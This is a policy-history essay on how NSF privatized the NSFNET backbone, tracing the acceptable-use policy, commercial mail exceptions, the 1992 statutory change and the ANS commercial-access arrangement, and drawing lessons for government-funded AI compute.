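# What the Privatization of NSFNET Suggests for Public AI Compute

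## NSFNET and public AI compute: the background

NSFNET was a computer network that linked researchers and universities. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that pays for research, funded it from 1985 to 1995. Its backbone, a long-distance, high-capacity network that connected smaller networks, was for several years the main trunk of the internet in the United States. From late 1987, a consortium of Michigan universities ran the backbone with IBM and the telephone company MCI. NSF retired it on April 30, 1995, by which time its users had moved to commercial networks.

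Public AI compute is computing capacity for artificial intelligence that government funds, owns or reserves for public purposes. Its operator is whoever runs the facility day to day, regardless of who owns or funds it. The operator is private if, for example, a science ministry pays for a hall of AI chips, a company houses and runs them, and university researchers get a fixed share of the hours. NSFNET combined public money with private operation in much the same way. Because its history is finished, one can trace what became of each rule the government attached to the network.

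### From supercomputers to a national backbone

NSFNET began as a way to give researchers access to scarce supercomputers. According to Kesan and Shah's critical legal history of its privatization, *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us* (2001), a panel that NSF convened in 1982 found that US researchers needed access to high-performance computers, and by 1984 NSF was setting up supercomputer centers and planning a network to reach them. In 1985 NSF hired Dennis Jennings, from University College Dublin, to lead the project. Jennings decided that the network should have three tiers and serve research in general, not just supercomputing. He also chose TCP/IP, a nonproprietary set of rules for addressing and forwarding packets of data.

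NSFNET had three tiers, with the backbone at the top. The middle tier consisted of regional networks, usually nonprofit at first, that each connected the campuses in their area. The campuses' own networks formed the bottom tier. A message from a chemist in Houston to a colleague in Ithaca went from the campus network to the Texas regional network, across the backbone, and through the New York regional network to the other campus.

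NSF paid a smaller share of the costs at each tier of the network below the backbone. Kahin (1990), in *Commercialization of the Internet*, reported that the regional networks used the backbone free of charge and that NSF covered about 40 percent of the operating costs of those it funded. No federal program paid for campus networks, though by Kahin's very rough estimate these cost seven to ten times as much each year as the backbone and regional networks combined. A rule on the use of the backbone therefore affected many users whose own equipment NSF had not paid for.

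The first NSFNET backbone opened late in 1986. It joined five supercomputer centers and the National Center for Atmospheric Research at 56,000 bits per second, and by mid-1987 it was overloaded. On June 15, 1987, NSF invited bids for a faster one.

### The 1987 agreement

NSF received six bids and rejected three as technically unresponsive. The other three were for $40 million, $25 million and $14 million. NSF chose the $14 million bid, although it had not scored highest on the technical criteria. Merit, the Michigan university consortium, led the bid and would manage and engineer the backbone, with IBM supplying the packet switches and software and MCI the circuits. The price was low because the bid's backers contributed their own resources. According to Kesan and Shah, MCI offered a $5 million discount on its lines, IBM about $10 million in equipment and services, and the State of Michigan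 $5 million.

IBM and MCI both expected to sell later what they learned on the backbone. Frazer's *NSFNET*, Merit's final report on its own project and therefore a friendly account, quotes an IBM manager who admitted that the company could not get adequate performance when it connected its mainframes to campus networks running TCP/IP. MCI was known for voice calls and wanted to learn how to carry data.

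NSF announced the award on November 24, 1987. It used a cooperative agreement, a federal funding instrument under which the agency stays involved in the work it pays for. An NSF official told Frazer that a contract was unsuitable because agencies use contracts only to procure specific goods and services for the government, and that a grant would not have let NSF guide the project significantly.

Stephen Wolff, who directed NSF's networking division, later had to account for that involvement to Congress. *Testimony of Dr. Stephen S. Wolff* (Wolff, 1992) lists a conference call with the partners every two weeks, a monthly engineering meeting, a quarterly executive committee, and an outside review after eighteen months that rated Merit's performance "excellent". Much of the day-to-day supervision was looser than this list suggests. Merit's chief engineer told Frazer that he would call Wolff,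 describe what he wanted to do, hear no objection, and do it without paperwork.

The timeline below gives speeds using the telephone industry's names for leased lines. T1 carries about 1.5 million bits per second, and T3 carries about 45 million.

| Date | Event | Backbone speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | NSF hires Jennings to lead the project | – |
| Late 1986 | First backbone opens, with six sites | 56,000 bits per second |
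| November 1987 | NSF announces the award to Merit, IBM and MCI | 56,000 bits per second |
| July 1988 | Merit and its partners open the new backbone, with 13 sites | T1 |
| September 1990 | The partners form a nonprofit company, ANS, to run the backbone | T1 |
| Late 1991 | The last of 16 faster sites is ready; traffic is still moving across in March 1992 | T3 |
| May 1993 | NSF invites bids for a design with several commercial backbones | T3 |
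| February 1994 | NSF names the operators of the points where those backbones will meet | T3 |
| April 30, 1995 | NSF retires the backbone, with more than 50,000 networks attached | – |

How much the federal government spent on NSFNET depends on which costs are included. NSF's commitment for the backbone rose from $14 million to $28 million by March 1992, while traffic grew more than fiftyfold, by Wolff's figures. According to Frazer, NSF paid $57.9 million over the full seven and a half years. Kesan and Shah put the whole NSFNET program, including regional networks and campus connections, at over $200 million. They also cite an estimate that other public sources, including state universities, probably spent more than $2 billion on networking alongside it. In 1990 NSF paid less than $3 million of the backbone's annual cost of about $10 million, and IBM and MCI covered most of the rest in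 contributed services.

### Commercialization, privatization, load shedding

In March 1990 about thirty people met by invitation at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government to discuss how the network might be privatized. NSF and Congress's Office of Technology Assessment sponsored the workshop. Participants came from Merit, IBM, MCI, AT&T, the White House budget office and two new internet service providers, PSI and UUNET. Brian Kahin of Harvard set out the issues in a memo published that November as RFC 1192, one of the numbered documents internet engineers use to share standards and reports.

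The memo's most useful passage is the distinction Wolff drew at the workshop between commercialization, which meant letting commercial users and providers onto the network, and privatization, which meant ending the federal role in providing or subsidizing the service. A government can commercialize a network while still paying for it. In principle, it can also privatize the network gradually. Wolff suggested doing this by giving the money to the network's users instead of to the network, so that they could buy service from whichever company they liked.

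Kahin considered where that money might go. In theory, the further down the chain it went, the more accountable providers would be to users. But NSF would then be dealing with 25 regional networks, 500 universities, or perhaps hundreds of thousands of researchers, instead of providing a single free backbone. Someone would also have to decide what the money could buy, such as whether a university could spend it on modems or a database subscription. Kahin noted that such decisions push a funding agency into a sort of regulatory role. I think this point in the memo is underrated, because it means the government can attach conditions to a subsidy even after it has stopped supplying the service.

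Kahin also remarked that the internet of 1990 was in some respects "already substantially privatized". Private companies owned the circuits and mostly ran the networks. Wolff's sense of the word depends instead on who provides or pays. Distinguishing the two senses makes it easier to understand much of the later quarrel over whether NSF had secretly privatized the backbone.

Kesan and Shah use two terms from the literature on privatization. Under contracting out, the government pays a private body to supply a service and keeps oversight of it. Under load shedding, the government stops supplying the service, leaves users to buy it on the market, and ends its direct oversight.

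From November 1987 the NSFNET backbone was contracted out in the economic sense, though not the legal one, but it was neither commercialized nor privatized as Wolff used the words. Commercialization began on a small scale in 1988, when the government let MCI's electronic mail service connect for "experimental use". The acceptable-use policy still reserved the backbone for research and scholarship. Commercialization became deliberate policy in September 1990, when NSF agreed that ANS could attach commercial customers. NSF was still paying for the service, so for the next four years the backbone was both commercialized and contracted out.

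NSF had wanted to shift its funding from the backbone to the users in 1992, when its original agreement with Merit ran out. But Wolff told Congress that the regional networks had said they were not ready to buy backbone service for themselves, and that other federal agencies feared unstable routing. The regional networks were later supposed to leave the backbone by October 1994. None met that deadline, and they moved to commercial providers over the following six months.

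The federal role continued after the backbone closed. NSF gave seventeen regional networks grants, tapering over four years, to help pay for their connections. It also paid MCI to run a new high-speed network for the supercomputer centers, which was roughly NSFNET's original purpose. Privatization was therefore still incomplete at that point by Wolff's strict definition. Kesan and Shah treat it as complete only after August 1996, when NSF announced that it would stop sponsoring the public exchange points between commercial backbones.

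The dates matter for the comparison with AI. If a condition lapsed in 1991, it did so while NSF was still paying and had a seat on the executive committee, whereas one that lapsed in 1995 may have ended because the funding did. A government that keeps funding AI compute while a company runs the machines is in the position NSF held before 1994, so it should be more concerned about any early losses.

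### A handover announced in advance

The official record suggests that the government deliberately moved NSFNET out of public hands, though some documents support this more strongly than others.

The earliest and vaguest of these plans is the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *A Research and Development Strategy for High Performance Computing*, dated November 20, 1987, four days before NSF announced the Merit award. The office, which advises the president on science, recommended a research network linking government, industry and higher education. It also called for moving federally funded research into industry "and finally to the marketplace", but that passage concerns computing technology in general and is compatible with the government running the network for decades. Kesan and Shah nonetheless count the strategy among the plans that contemplated a transition to the private sector.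 The strategy also set out the three stages of upgrades that later plans built on: first T1, then T3, then a network running at billions of bits per second.

By 1989 federal policy was no longer vague. In May the federal committee that coordinated the agencies' research networks wrote that the second and third stages should be run so that "industry will then be able to supplant the government" as the supplier. In September the White House science office published an implementation plan for the National Research and Education Network (NREN), the larger network that NSFNET was meant to grow into. Its third stage would include "a specific, structured process" for turning a government operation into a commercial service. Kahin opened the workshop memo with both passages, so participants at Harvard had before them evidence that privatization was already declared policy.

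The *National High-Performance Computer Technology Act* (Gore, 1989) proposed $400 million over five years for the network. Gore, then a senator, told the Senate that the market could not be relied on to build such a network unaided, just as it had not built the interstate highways. But the bill also required that the network "be phased out when commercial networks can meet the networking needs of American researchers". Gore saw public money as a way to show companies that a market existed. By April 1990, the bill also required the network to foster competition and private investment.

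No one influential seems to have objected to privatizing the network. Kesan and Shah found little public debate, and the main dispute between Gore and the Bush administration was over who should pay in the early years. Privatization also fit NSF's past practice. NSF had funded campus computing centers and then stopped once the market could supply them, and in the early 1980s it had made financial self-sufficiency a condition of its grant for CSNET, a network for computer scientists. Wolff told Frazer that an agency with limited money cannot start new things unless it stops doing old ones. In its 1993 call for bids, NSF cited the growth of the data-networking industry among its reasons for a new design.

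The plan passed the test in Gore's bill, because commercial networks were carrying the researchers' traffic by 1995. Anyone who argues that NSFNET's privatization failed needs a different test and has to say where it comes from.

The plans lacked a method for privatizing the network. The 1989 White House report gave each agency its tasks, but Kesan and Shah point out that it made none of them responsible for the transition. An NSF official conceded to Congress that year that the report was unclear on how to privatize, and said the agency would pay for studies, which led to the Harvard workshop. The 1987 agreement with Merit didn't help, because it was not written with commercial use of the backbone in mind. Gore's phase-out clause had a similar gap. It set a test for when the government should leave, but put no duty on the companies that would take its place.

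### The conditions to follow

Two kinds of public condition matter for the comparison. A safety condition is a duty attached to a facility or its use to limit harm. For AI compute, it might be a security standard for the data center, a review of risky projects before they run, or an obligation to report incidents. Gore's bill contained an early, similar provision, which directed the federal standards institute to work with the National Security Agency on standards that would include "enhanced security for the Network". The clause required the agencies to write the standards but did not require whoever ran the network to meet them.

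An openness condition is a duty to keep access, results, standards or terms open to people outside the operator's own customers. NSF's TCP/IP mandate is the clearest example, because any manufacturer could build equipment to the standard and any network that followed it could connect. Wolff credited the mandate with creating an industry. He testified that before NSFNET the most widely used packet switch ran at 56,000 bits per second and cost $120,000, and that by 1992 a T1 switch cost well under $10,000. He was defending his own program, and hardware was getting cheaper anyway, so the mandate was probably only partly responsible.

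NSFNET carried other public conditions or expectations, some written down more firmly than others. Traffic was to serve research and education, networks were to exchange traffic on fair terms, and remote and poorer institutions were to get service. The government handed over the network, as it had intended. Which of these conditions survived the handover, which did not, and why?

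## The acceptable-use policy and how it was loosened

NSF's acceptable-use policy (AUP) applied only to traffic on the backbone. Regional networks wrote their own policies, and *Toward a Public Metanetwork* (Kahin and McConnell, 1992) explains that NSF did not dictate these even to the networks it funded. A company could therefore send a sales order across town if its regional network allowed it, but the AUP barred it from sending the same order across the country on the backbone.

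Between 1988 and 1992, NSF revised the policy twice and granted exceptions to it. Congress then changed the law behind the policy, and the policy ended in 1995 along with the backbone.

### What each version said

From 1988 to mid-1990 NSF worked from a draft acceptable-use policy. The draft's stated purpose, as quoted in Kahin's workshop memo, was "scientific research and other scholarly activities". In an interim policy dated July 3, NSF (1990) changed this to supporting "research and education in and among academic institutions in the U.S." Kahin described the policy as otherwise the same, so the draft probably already contained the interim policy's more detailed clauses. Under those clauses, activities "in direct support" of an acceptable use were also acceptable. Commercial activities by for-profit institutions were "generally not acceptable" unless they qualified as such support. Research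 at for-profit institutions "may or may not be consistent" with the network's purposes. NSF would review both kinds of use case by case.

In the next version of the policy, NSF provided the backbone for "open research and education in and among US research and instructional institutions" and extended access to the "research arms of for-profit firms when engaged in open scholarly communication and research". NSF also added clauses banning advertising and addressing personal use, which the interim policy had not covered.

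Sources disagree about when the policy changed. The history website Living Internet gives March 1991. *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic* (Cerf, 2015) replies to a message saying that NSF's own website once gave the same month for a change allowing commercial traffic. Documents from the time point to February 1992. On January 24 of that year, Wolff (1992), in *Scriptural Texts for Acceptable Use*, told a mailing list on the commercialization of the internet that a new policy was "about to be issued". Wolff announced on February 19 that it was available, and Partan (1992), in *access to and acceptable use of NREN networks*, posted the full text the same day, with a file listing stamped February 11. Kahin and McConnell, writing that May, state that the policy's 1990 statement of purpose remained in force until February 1992, which rules out a March 1991 text admitting corporate laboratories.

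The last version of the policy (NSF, 1992) is headed June, and its general principle is identical to that of the February version. NSF did not change the wording after Congress changed the law in October 1992. When a critic asked in December 1993 whether NSF had updated the policy since June 1992, Wolff replied "No, we haven't" in *what has NSF done to follow congressional AUP mandate?* (1993).

The written policy narrowed in 1990 before it loosened in 1992. The purpose stated in 1988 covered scientific research without naming any type of institution, but the 1990 version mentioned only academic institutions. In 1992 NSF expressly allowed company scientists to use the backbone, but only for open work, so the change did not help a laboratory that wanted to send secret product designs over it.

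### Five uses of the backbone

Lexis is a paid database of court decisions and other legal texts. Kahin listed it among the commercial services that could be sold to universities over the network, so it makes a good test case. The table applies each version of the policy to a Lexis search and four other uses. The verdicts are interpretations of the policy's wording, not NSF rulings.

| Use | 1988 draft | Interim policy, July 1990 | Policy from February 1992 |
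|---|---|---|---|
| A law student's Lexis search for a class | Acceptable, as scholarly activity | Acceptable, as support for instruction at a nonprofit school | Acceptable, as support for instruction |
| The same search by a company's lawyers | Not acceptable | Generally not acceptable, subject to NSF's review | Not acceptable |
| A personal email | Not acceptable on a strict reading | Not acceptable on a strict reading | Acceptable if incidental to research or teaching |
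| A message through a commercial mail relay | Acceptable by special permission | Acceptable if at least one end had an approved purpose | Depends on the message's purpose |
| A corporate laboratory's file transfer | Arguably acceptable, as scientific research | NSF decides, unless the transfer is for a university project | Acceptable if the research is open |

The table has no column for the 1992 law because NSF did not rewrite the policy after it passed. The company lawyers' search remained unacceptable on the NSFNET backbone until the network closed. After that, no NSF rule applied to any of the five uses on the commercial backbones.

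Kahin and McConnell stressed that acceptability depended on the use rather than the user. If the law student also worked evenings for a law firm and ran a search for one of its clients, that search would have been an unacceptable for-profit activity under the 1992 text, even from the same university terminal. Conversely, the company's lawyers might have been able to argue in 1990 that their search was acceptable if they were looking up the law on a research project the company was carrying out for a university. The interim policy accepted communication between companies engaged in such a project.

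Personal email was the most awkward case. Under the 1992 text, NSF accepted communication incidental to an acceptable use and ruled out only "extensive" private use. A professor could clearly add a dinner invitation to a note about an experiment, but neither clause covered an email containing only the invitation, though NSF probably would not have objected to it.

The unclear wording also discouraged uses that NSF allowed. Kahin found very little delivery of commercial databases over the regional networks, and even less over the backbone, even though NSF allowed companies to sell them to universities. Some database companies did not know about this opportunity or feared losing control of their product, but the regional networks were also uneasy about the usage policies.

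### Exceptions for commercial mail

The best-known exception, from 1988, was for MCI Mail, MCI's paid email service. Vinton Cerf, one of the service's architects, obtained the permission and linked MCI Mail to NSFNET. Route Fifty's *Remembering MCI Mail* (2007) dates the link to July 1989 and says no other company had done this before.

By then, mail had been passing between MCI's customers and researchers for years, though less directly. *Intermail and Commercial Mail Relay services* (Westine, DeSchon and colleagues, 1990) describes a relay at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute that, from 1983, forwarded messages between the internet and three commercial systems: MCI Mail, Telemail and Dialcom. The relay's software had to imitate a human user of each commercial service, because almost none of them had a way for machines to connect. The Defense Department's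 research agency paid for the relay. Under the relay's own rule, at least one end of any exchange had to be related to a use that a federal agency accepted, so nobody could use it merely to connect two commercial systems.

There were good research reasons for allowing such links. Oceanographers and astronomers had accounts on Sciencenet, a commercial mail service resold from Telemail, and used the relay to write to colleagues at universities. Editors of computer science journals used the relay to exchange manuscripts with authors. NSF itself had mailboxes on Dialcom. A strict ban on commercial mail would have cut NSF off from some of the researchers it funded.

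Other companies soon got permission too. *NO "settlements" as part of Internet History* (Cerf, 2020) names CompuServe, OnTyme and Telemail. Cerf was unsure whether the original permission, for MCI Mail, had come from the Federal Networking Council, a committee of the agencies that ran research networks, or from its predecessor. It was presumably the predecessor, which still used its old name in its May 1989 plan. If so, the committee that approved the MCI Mail exception was also planning the handover to industry.

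In 2015 Cerf described these permissions as "some bending of AUP". By 1992, according to Kahin and McConnell, mail moved freely across the internet regardless of its origin or destination. This went well beyond the Southern California relay's rule that one end have an approved purpose. It also benefited the companies. Kahin reported that three times as much traffic went from the internet to MCI Mail as came back, largely because MCI's subscribers could join the internet's free mailing lists, while MCI's charges to senders discouraged lists on its own side.

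### What counted as support

NSF could also approve commercial traffic if it found that the traffic supported research or education. For instance, a company that sold laboratory software might need to send a correction to a university customer, which would help the customer's research even though the company was acting for profit. The 1992 policy went further and allowed announcements of new products for use in research or teaching, "but not advertising of any kind". A manufacturer could therefore tell a chemist that a new spectrometer existed.

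NSF applied this test generously. Kahin and McConnell reported that it almost always approved proposed commercial uses that supported research and education, but only on an "experimental basis". That did little to reassure a company deciding whether to build a product around the network, since NSF could end the experiment. ANS, which had its own use policy, could promise equivalent service on a continuing basis.

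The regional networks applied the same test to their customers. John Curran, who connected customers to NSFNET through them, remembered being told consistently that a link must be "in support of research and education", even when the customer was a commercial firm. For a while providers asked each prospective customer for a research purpose. Curran (2015), in *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, wrote that they stopped once NSF changed the policy. He first dated the change to 1991, then to late 1990, and finally identified it as the new purpose clause of mid-1990.

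If Curran's final identification is right, providers relaxed when NSF narrowed the stated purpose to academic institutions. Curran conceded that the rewording was not much of a change. Providers may have taken the word "education", which had not appeared in the 1988 purpose, as a sign of a broader mission. These are memories from twenty-five years later, so they are better evidence that the questions stopped than of when or why they stopped.

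### An honor system

The AUP depended on the purpose of each use, which can't be determined from a packet of data. Kahin and McConnell reproduced Merit's count of traffic on the T1 backbone for March 1992, which sorted 8.9 billion packets by port number, a label that usually indicates which type of program sent the data. File transfers made up about half of the data, but a file from a university astronomer would have had the same port number as one from a bank's accounting department. About a fifth of the packets used ports that the count grouped as "other".

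NSF therefore relied on people farther from the backbone. Westine and colleagues wrote that managers of mail relays were responsible for ensuring that messages entering the internet met the policy of the agency providing access. Yet most agencies' policies were still drafts in July 1990, and none was available online. The Southern California relay kept records, but a script only counted the messages to and from each commercial system. Neither the interim policy nor its 1992 successor provided for inspections or penalties. Both let NSF settle questions about particular uses, but someone had to raise those questions first.

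Some users objected to the discretion this gave NSF. In November 1990 John Gilmore argued on the commercialization mailing list that a technical fix then under discussion would in effect ban sexual material from NSFNET, and he challenged Wolff to write that down as the real rule. Molnar replied in *acceptable use policy* (1990) that guidelines "have to be somewhat vague" for the sake of the authority applying them. Vague wording made the exceptions for mail and research support easier to grant, but it also made it hard for anyone outside NSF to tell an exception from a violation.

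At the Harvard workshop in 1990, Wolff had suggested that NSF bar electronic mail and news from the backbone so that private companies would build a national mail service. Routers could have enforced the ban by port number, without anyone having to determine the purpose of the traffic. Kahin calculated that the ban would cut backbone traffic by about 30 percent, but that growth would offset the reduction in two months. It would also have hurt the weaker regional networks, which needed mail to attract members. In March 1992, mail and news still accounted for 19 percent of packets on the backbone.

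Recollections suggest that enforcement of the AUP was weak. In the thread that Cerf joined in 2015, Jonathan Grudin recalled visiting the Information Sciences Institute in 1993 and remarking that commercial traffic seemed to have begun. He was told emphatically that this was because enforcement was lax. This is one visitor's anecdote about one institute, but it fits the treatment of mail. The policy had more effect on interactive services, such as logging in to a distant computer or fetching a file from it. Kahin and McConnell reported that the AUP prevented The World in Boston and Netcom in California, which sold internet access to the public, from offering these services across the backbone.

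### The networks that the ban encouraged

Companies paid to get around the AUP, which is the clearest evidence that it restricted them. UUNET's AlterNet and PSI could both use the NSFNET backbone for free for traffic that qualified, but each also had its own transcontinental backbone for traffic that did not. Leasing lines across the country would have made little sense if NSF's free network had carried everything.

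AlterNet's and PSI's customers were mostly companies that knew the internet from academic life and wanted to use it for proprietary research and other business. The two networks concentrated on metropolitan areas with many technology companies, such as San Francisco, Boston and Washington. A third network, CERFnet, which had started with NSF funding, joined them in California.

The AUP helped create a private industry by making the public network less useful to business. Kahin's memo suggests that the subsidy alone would have discouraged private investment, because a free backbone drew a large and growing group of users to a service no company could match on price. The ban on commercial traffic left business customers for private networks to serve. If NSF had carried that traffic free of charge from 1988, AlterNet and PSI would have had much less to sell.

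The acceptable-use policy was inconvenient for everyone involved. Kahin and McConnell observed that it separated the commercial and noncommercial sides of the internet and caused considerable confusion about what the internet was. By 1992 Netcom was selling unlimited dial-up access for $17.50 a month, and The World charged $20 for twenty hours. But subscribers whose purpose did not qualify under the policy could not use the backbone to log in to computers at the more than one thousand institutions connected to NSFNET.

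The ban had first given the commercial providers a market but then limited its growth, so they began to press for change. In 1991, AlterNet, PSI and CERFnet formed the Commercial Internet Exchange to pass unrestricted traffic among themselves. Its chairman and the president of the association of mostly nonprofit regional networks were among those who attacked the AUP at a congressional hearing in March 1992.

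### What Congress changed

The AUP rested on a clause in NSF's founding statute (U.S. Code, *§ 1862. Functions*) that directs NSF to support the development and use of computer technologies "primarily for research and education in the sciences and engineering". Representative Rick Boucher, who chaired the hearing in March 1992, questioned whether the clause required a use policy at all. NSF cited the clause in response but conceded that the AUP "may be more restrictive than is legally required". That seems right, because the AUP required every use to qualify, while a network could carry a good deal of other traffic and still serve research "primarily".

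NSF had already tried to go as far as the statute allowed. In the January message announcing the new policy, Wolff wrote that it was the work of an advisory committee and NSF's general counsel, and would represent the "most liberal possible interpretation" of the law. By his account, NSF could go no further until Congress changed the law. By May, Kahin and McConnell had reported that Boucher planned to attach an amendment to a suitable bill.

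The U.S. Congress expanded NSF's authority through a bill about training technicians at two-year colleges, the *Scientific and Advanced-Technology Act of 1992*. The bill passed the Senate on October 2 and the House the next day, and became law on October 23. Section 4, headed "Administrative amendment", added a single sentence to NSF's statute. It authorizes NSF to support researchers' and educators' access to computer networks that "may be used substantially for purposes in addition to research and education", provided that the other uses tend to improve the networks' "overall capabilities" for serving researchers and educators.

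Under this test, NSF could judge commercial use by its effect on the network as a whole. A company lawyer's Lexis search no longer had to serve research itself, as long as having such customers tended to make the network better for researchers, for example because their fees helped pay for faster lines. Wolff read the provision this way in 1993, writing that additional uses must in some sense "pay their way", though not necessarily in cash. Commercial traffic that congested the network and contributed nothing would presumably fail the test.

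Almost any paying customer could meet the law's test. Congress did not define the network's "overall capabilities" or require NSF to measure them. It also did not require a finding before commercial traffic began or a report afterwards. The sentence only gives NSF authority, so NSF did not have to admit anyone. A second law added the same sentence two weeks later. Congress removed the duplicate in 1998, and the original is still in force.

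NSF used its new freedom when it designed the backbone's replacement. Under the 1993 call for bids, private carriers would take over ordinary long-distance traffic. The exchange points where their networks met would have no use policy, and Wolff described them as treating all packets and all providers equally. Only the new high-speed network for the supercomputer centers would restrict traffic, and even its operator could share the network for its own purposes. Wolff wrote that NSF had "all but done away with" the AUP rather than updating it.

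### Was it erosion?

One could read this history as companies and a compliant agency wearing away a public-interest rule. MCI, a partner in running the backbone, got a commercial exception for its mail service four years before Congress changed the law. NSF called its approvals experimental and almost never refused a request. Providers stopped asking customers why they wanted to connect. As late as March 1992, an NSF official testified in the House Subcommittee on Science's *Management of NSF Network* (1992) that the government program was primarily for research and education, "not general purpose usage", although mail of every kind was already crossing the backbone.

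Kesan and Shah accept that privatization was the right course, but argue that NSF repeatedly acted without transparency or public input. The history of the AUP partly supports this criticism. Users could read the policy, but NSF decided the experimental approvals internally, case by case, and Congress put the decisive amendment in a bill about something else. NSF was also poor at checking whether its conditions were met. Cook (1994), in *Conditions of NSFnet privatization apparently not Enforced*, reported that NSF had no documents showing whether ANS had met the terms on which it could sell commercial access.

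NSF banned commercial use of the backbone because its statute directed it to support computing primarily for research and education. Kahin also mentions worries that commercial services would overload the backbone and that a subsidized network would compete unfairly with private data carriers, so the ban protected some companies' business as well as researchers' capacity. It also kept people out. Kahin and McConnell noted that the commercial side of the internet was in one sense the more public side, because almost anyone could use it for almost anything. The documents therefore do not support the idea that the ban was a protection the public lost through neglect.

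The ban's removal was also deliberate. Federal plans had called for commercial service since 1989. NSF's lawyers read the old statute as broadly as they thought it allowed, Congress amended it, and NSF then designed a network in which ordinary traffic needed no approved purpose. Because the government ended the rule openly and by law, "erosion" is a misleading description of the rule as a whole, though it reasonably describes enforcement between 1988 and 1992, especially for email.

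Besides the commercial ban, the 1992 acceptable-use policy prohibited advertising and required that companies' research on the backbone be open. It accepted communication with foreign researchers only if their networks gave American researchers reciprocal access. Kahin and McConnell thought Boucher's amendment might allow anything except unsolicited advertising and other unsolicited mass messages, but Congress wrote no such exception into the Act. Cerf told Route Fifty that in 1989 MCI Mail's designers had never thought something like spam could happen.

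There were sound reasons to stop screening traffic by commercial purpose, but they did not justify dropping the advertising ban or the openness requirement. Neither the Act nor Wolff's description of the new design mentions those clauses. NSF had put them in a policy that applied to "use of the NSFNET Backbone only", so they no longer applied once the backbone shut down.

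## The contractor that also sold access

From September 1990, the company that ran the NSFNET backbone, Advanced Network and Services (ANS), could also sell service outside the acceptable-use policy. Merit, IBM and MCI created ANS as a nonprofit corporation. Merit had told NSF about the plan in a letter of June 28, 1990. According to Kesan and Shah, the New York Times reported in mid-July that competing networking companies feared ANS would benefit from its ties to IBM and MCI.

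Wolff answered for NSF on September 10 in a one-page letter, which Schrader later published in full in *Secret NSF-Merit/ANS Agreements* (1991). NSF agreed that Merit could subcontract the backbone to the new corporation, ANS, though NSF would still deal with Merit under the 1987 cooperative agreement. It also let ANS "solicit and attach to the NSFNET Backbone new users, including commercial users", on two conditions. The new users had to pay at least the full average cost of their connection, the traffic they added and related support, and ANS had to spend the payments on improving the network so that the service Merit owed NSF did not get worse.

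Wolff noted in the letter that NSF's Division of Grants and Contracts had agreed to "the above two paragraphs", which dealt with the subcontract and some joint studies. The permission to connect commercial users comes in the paragraph after that note. Nothing in the letter indicates that NSF's contracts staff approved this permission, which was the letter's most valuable term.

Merit, IBM and MCI (1990) announced the new company, ANS, on September 17. Their press release described an organization that would run the backbone and serve researchers and educators in universities, federal laboratories and the private sector. As Kesan and Shah point out, neither the partners nor NSF announced that ANS could now solicit commercial customers.

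### One set of lines, two networks

NSF also changed what it paid for as it moved from the T1 backbone to the faster T3 backbone. It had sole use of the T1 network. ANS owned the packet switches on the T3 backbone and leased the circuits from MCI and others, and NSF paid Merit, which bought service from ANS. NSFNET thus became a service on a larger private network, ANSNet, which ANS could also use for its own customers.

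NSFNET and ANSNet used the same lines and switches. In April 1991 a message on the commercialization mailing list quoted Wolff's explanation that they shared a physical plant but were "logically distinct nets", so they could have different use policies. Kesan and Shah add that congestion on ANSNet would also have slowed NSFNET.

Network numbers separated the two. Each network on the internet had a number, which appeared in the packets it sent. Wolff (1991), in *The WEIS/AUPPERLE letter*, wrote that some network owners had declared all traffic from their numbers to be commercial. Engineers could set a switch to keep packets from a particular number out of a particular network, without judging the purpose of each packet.

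ANSNet and NSFNET shared gateways, the points where the backbone met the regional networks. In a May 24, 1991 email, Wolff confirmed that ANS could move commercial traffic in both directions across the NSF-sponsored gateways.

This arrangement would have helped the company lawyers whose Lexis search did not qualify under the AUP. Suppose Lexis was on a regional network that accepted commercial traffic. If the lawyers' employer bought its connection from PSI, PSI could not pass the search across the NSFNET backbone. Wolff told Congress that private providers could use the backbone to exchange qualifying traffic with NSFNET's clients, but not to connect their own paying customers. If the employer bought from ANS, the search could travel over the backbone's lines as ANSNet traffic and reach the regional network through an NSF-sponsored gateway. Only ANS had NSF's permission to bring commercial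 traffic through those gateways, so no other company could offer this.

As a nonprofit, ANS could not yet sell commercial access itself. On May 30, 1991, it set up a for-profit subsidiary, ANS CO+RE Systems, which could sell access and accept investment from IBM and MCI. The subsidiary got its first commercial customer in September.

But ANS could not force commercial traffic on a regional network. Wolff wrote that a regional network should not have to use its own resources to keep out traffic it had done nothing to attract, so NSF had asked ANS to block that traffic. A regional network that wanted it had to sign an agreement with ANS. PSI's co-founder asked why ANS was trying to get NEARNet, New England's regional network, to sign one for a connection NSF had bought. Wolff replied that he didn't think there was any pressure.

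Few regional networks signed, which limited the reach of Dialog, a large seller of database searches. Wolff agreed that a researcher could use Dialog over NSFNET, but said the company would not guarantee that all its traffic was for research and education. Dialog therefore connected as a commercial customer. Schrader, PSI's president, later told the House Subcommittee on Science that Dialog could then reach fewer than 5 percent of internet users, so it switched to an ordinary connection and agreed to follow NSF's policy. He suspected that ANS had used Dialog to attract the regional networks, since those that did not sign could not reach Dialog's databases. If his figure is right, ANS's privilege was worth little at first, though its value would have grown with each regional network that signed.

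### How the terms became public

Schrader learned of the agreements by accident, when Alan Weis, the president of ANS, mentioned them while Schrader was asking him about the company's plan for sharing commercial revenue. By Schrader's account, he spent seven weeks asking ANS and NSF for copies, and people stopped taking his calls. Wolff supplied them after Schrader threatened to file a Freedom of Information Act request. Schrader posted the letter and the May 1991 email on December 7, 1991, almost fifteen months after NSF granted the permission.

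Eleven days later, Markoff reported in the New York Times that a debate had broken out over whether the government had given the IBM-MCI venture an unfair advantage (*U.S. Said to Play Favorites in Promoting Nationwide Computer Network*, 1991).

Schrader's claim that NSF had privatized the backbone in secret is true of the terms, but less so of the arrangement as a whole. He himself recalled Weis telling a Harvard workshop in November 1990 that "in essence, we have privatized the NSFNet". People on the mailing list were discussing ANS's separate use policy by April 1991, and ANS CO+RE opened the next month. Competitors could have known that ANS sold commercial access, but not what it owed the public in return, so they could not easily ask NSF for the same deal.

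Neither document promises ANS an exclusive right. ANS had one in practice because NSF authorized nobody else. Kesan and Shah argue that NSF should have invited bids for the right to sell commercial access, since other companies were already running commercial backbones. Wolff (1991), in *ANS Competitor to Announce?*, stressed that Merit won its award in an open competition. But that competition took place in 1987, and the resulting agreement was not written with commercial use in mind, so the bidders had not competed for the right that ANS later received.

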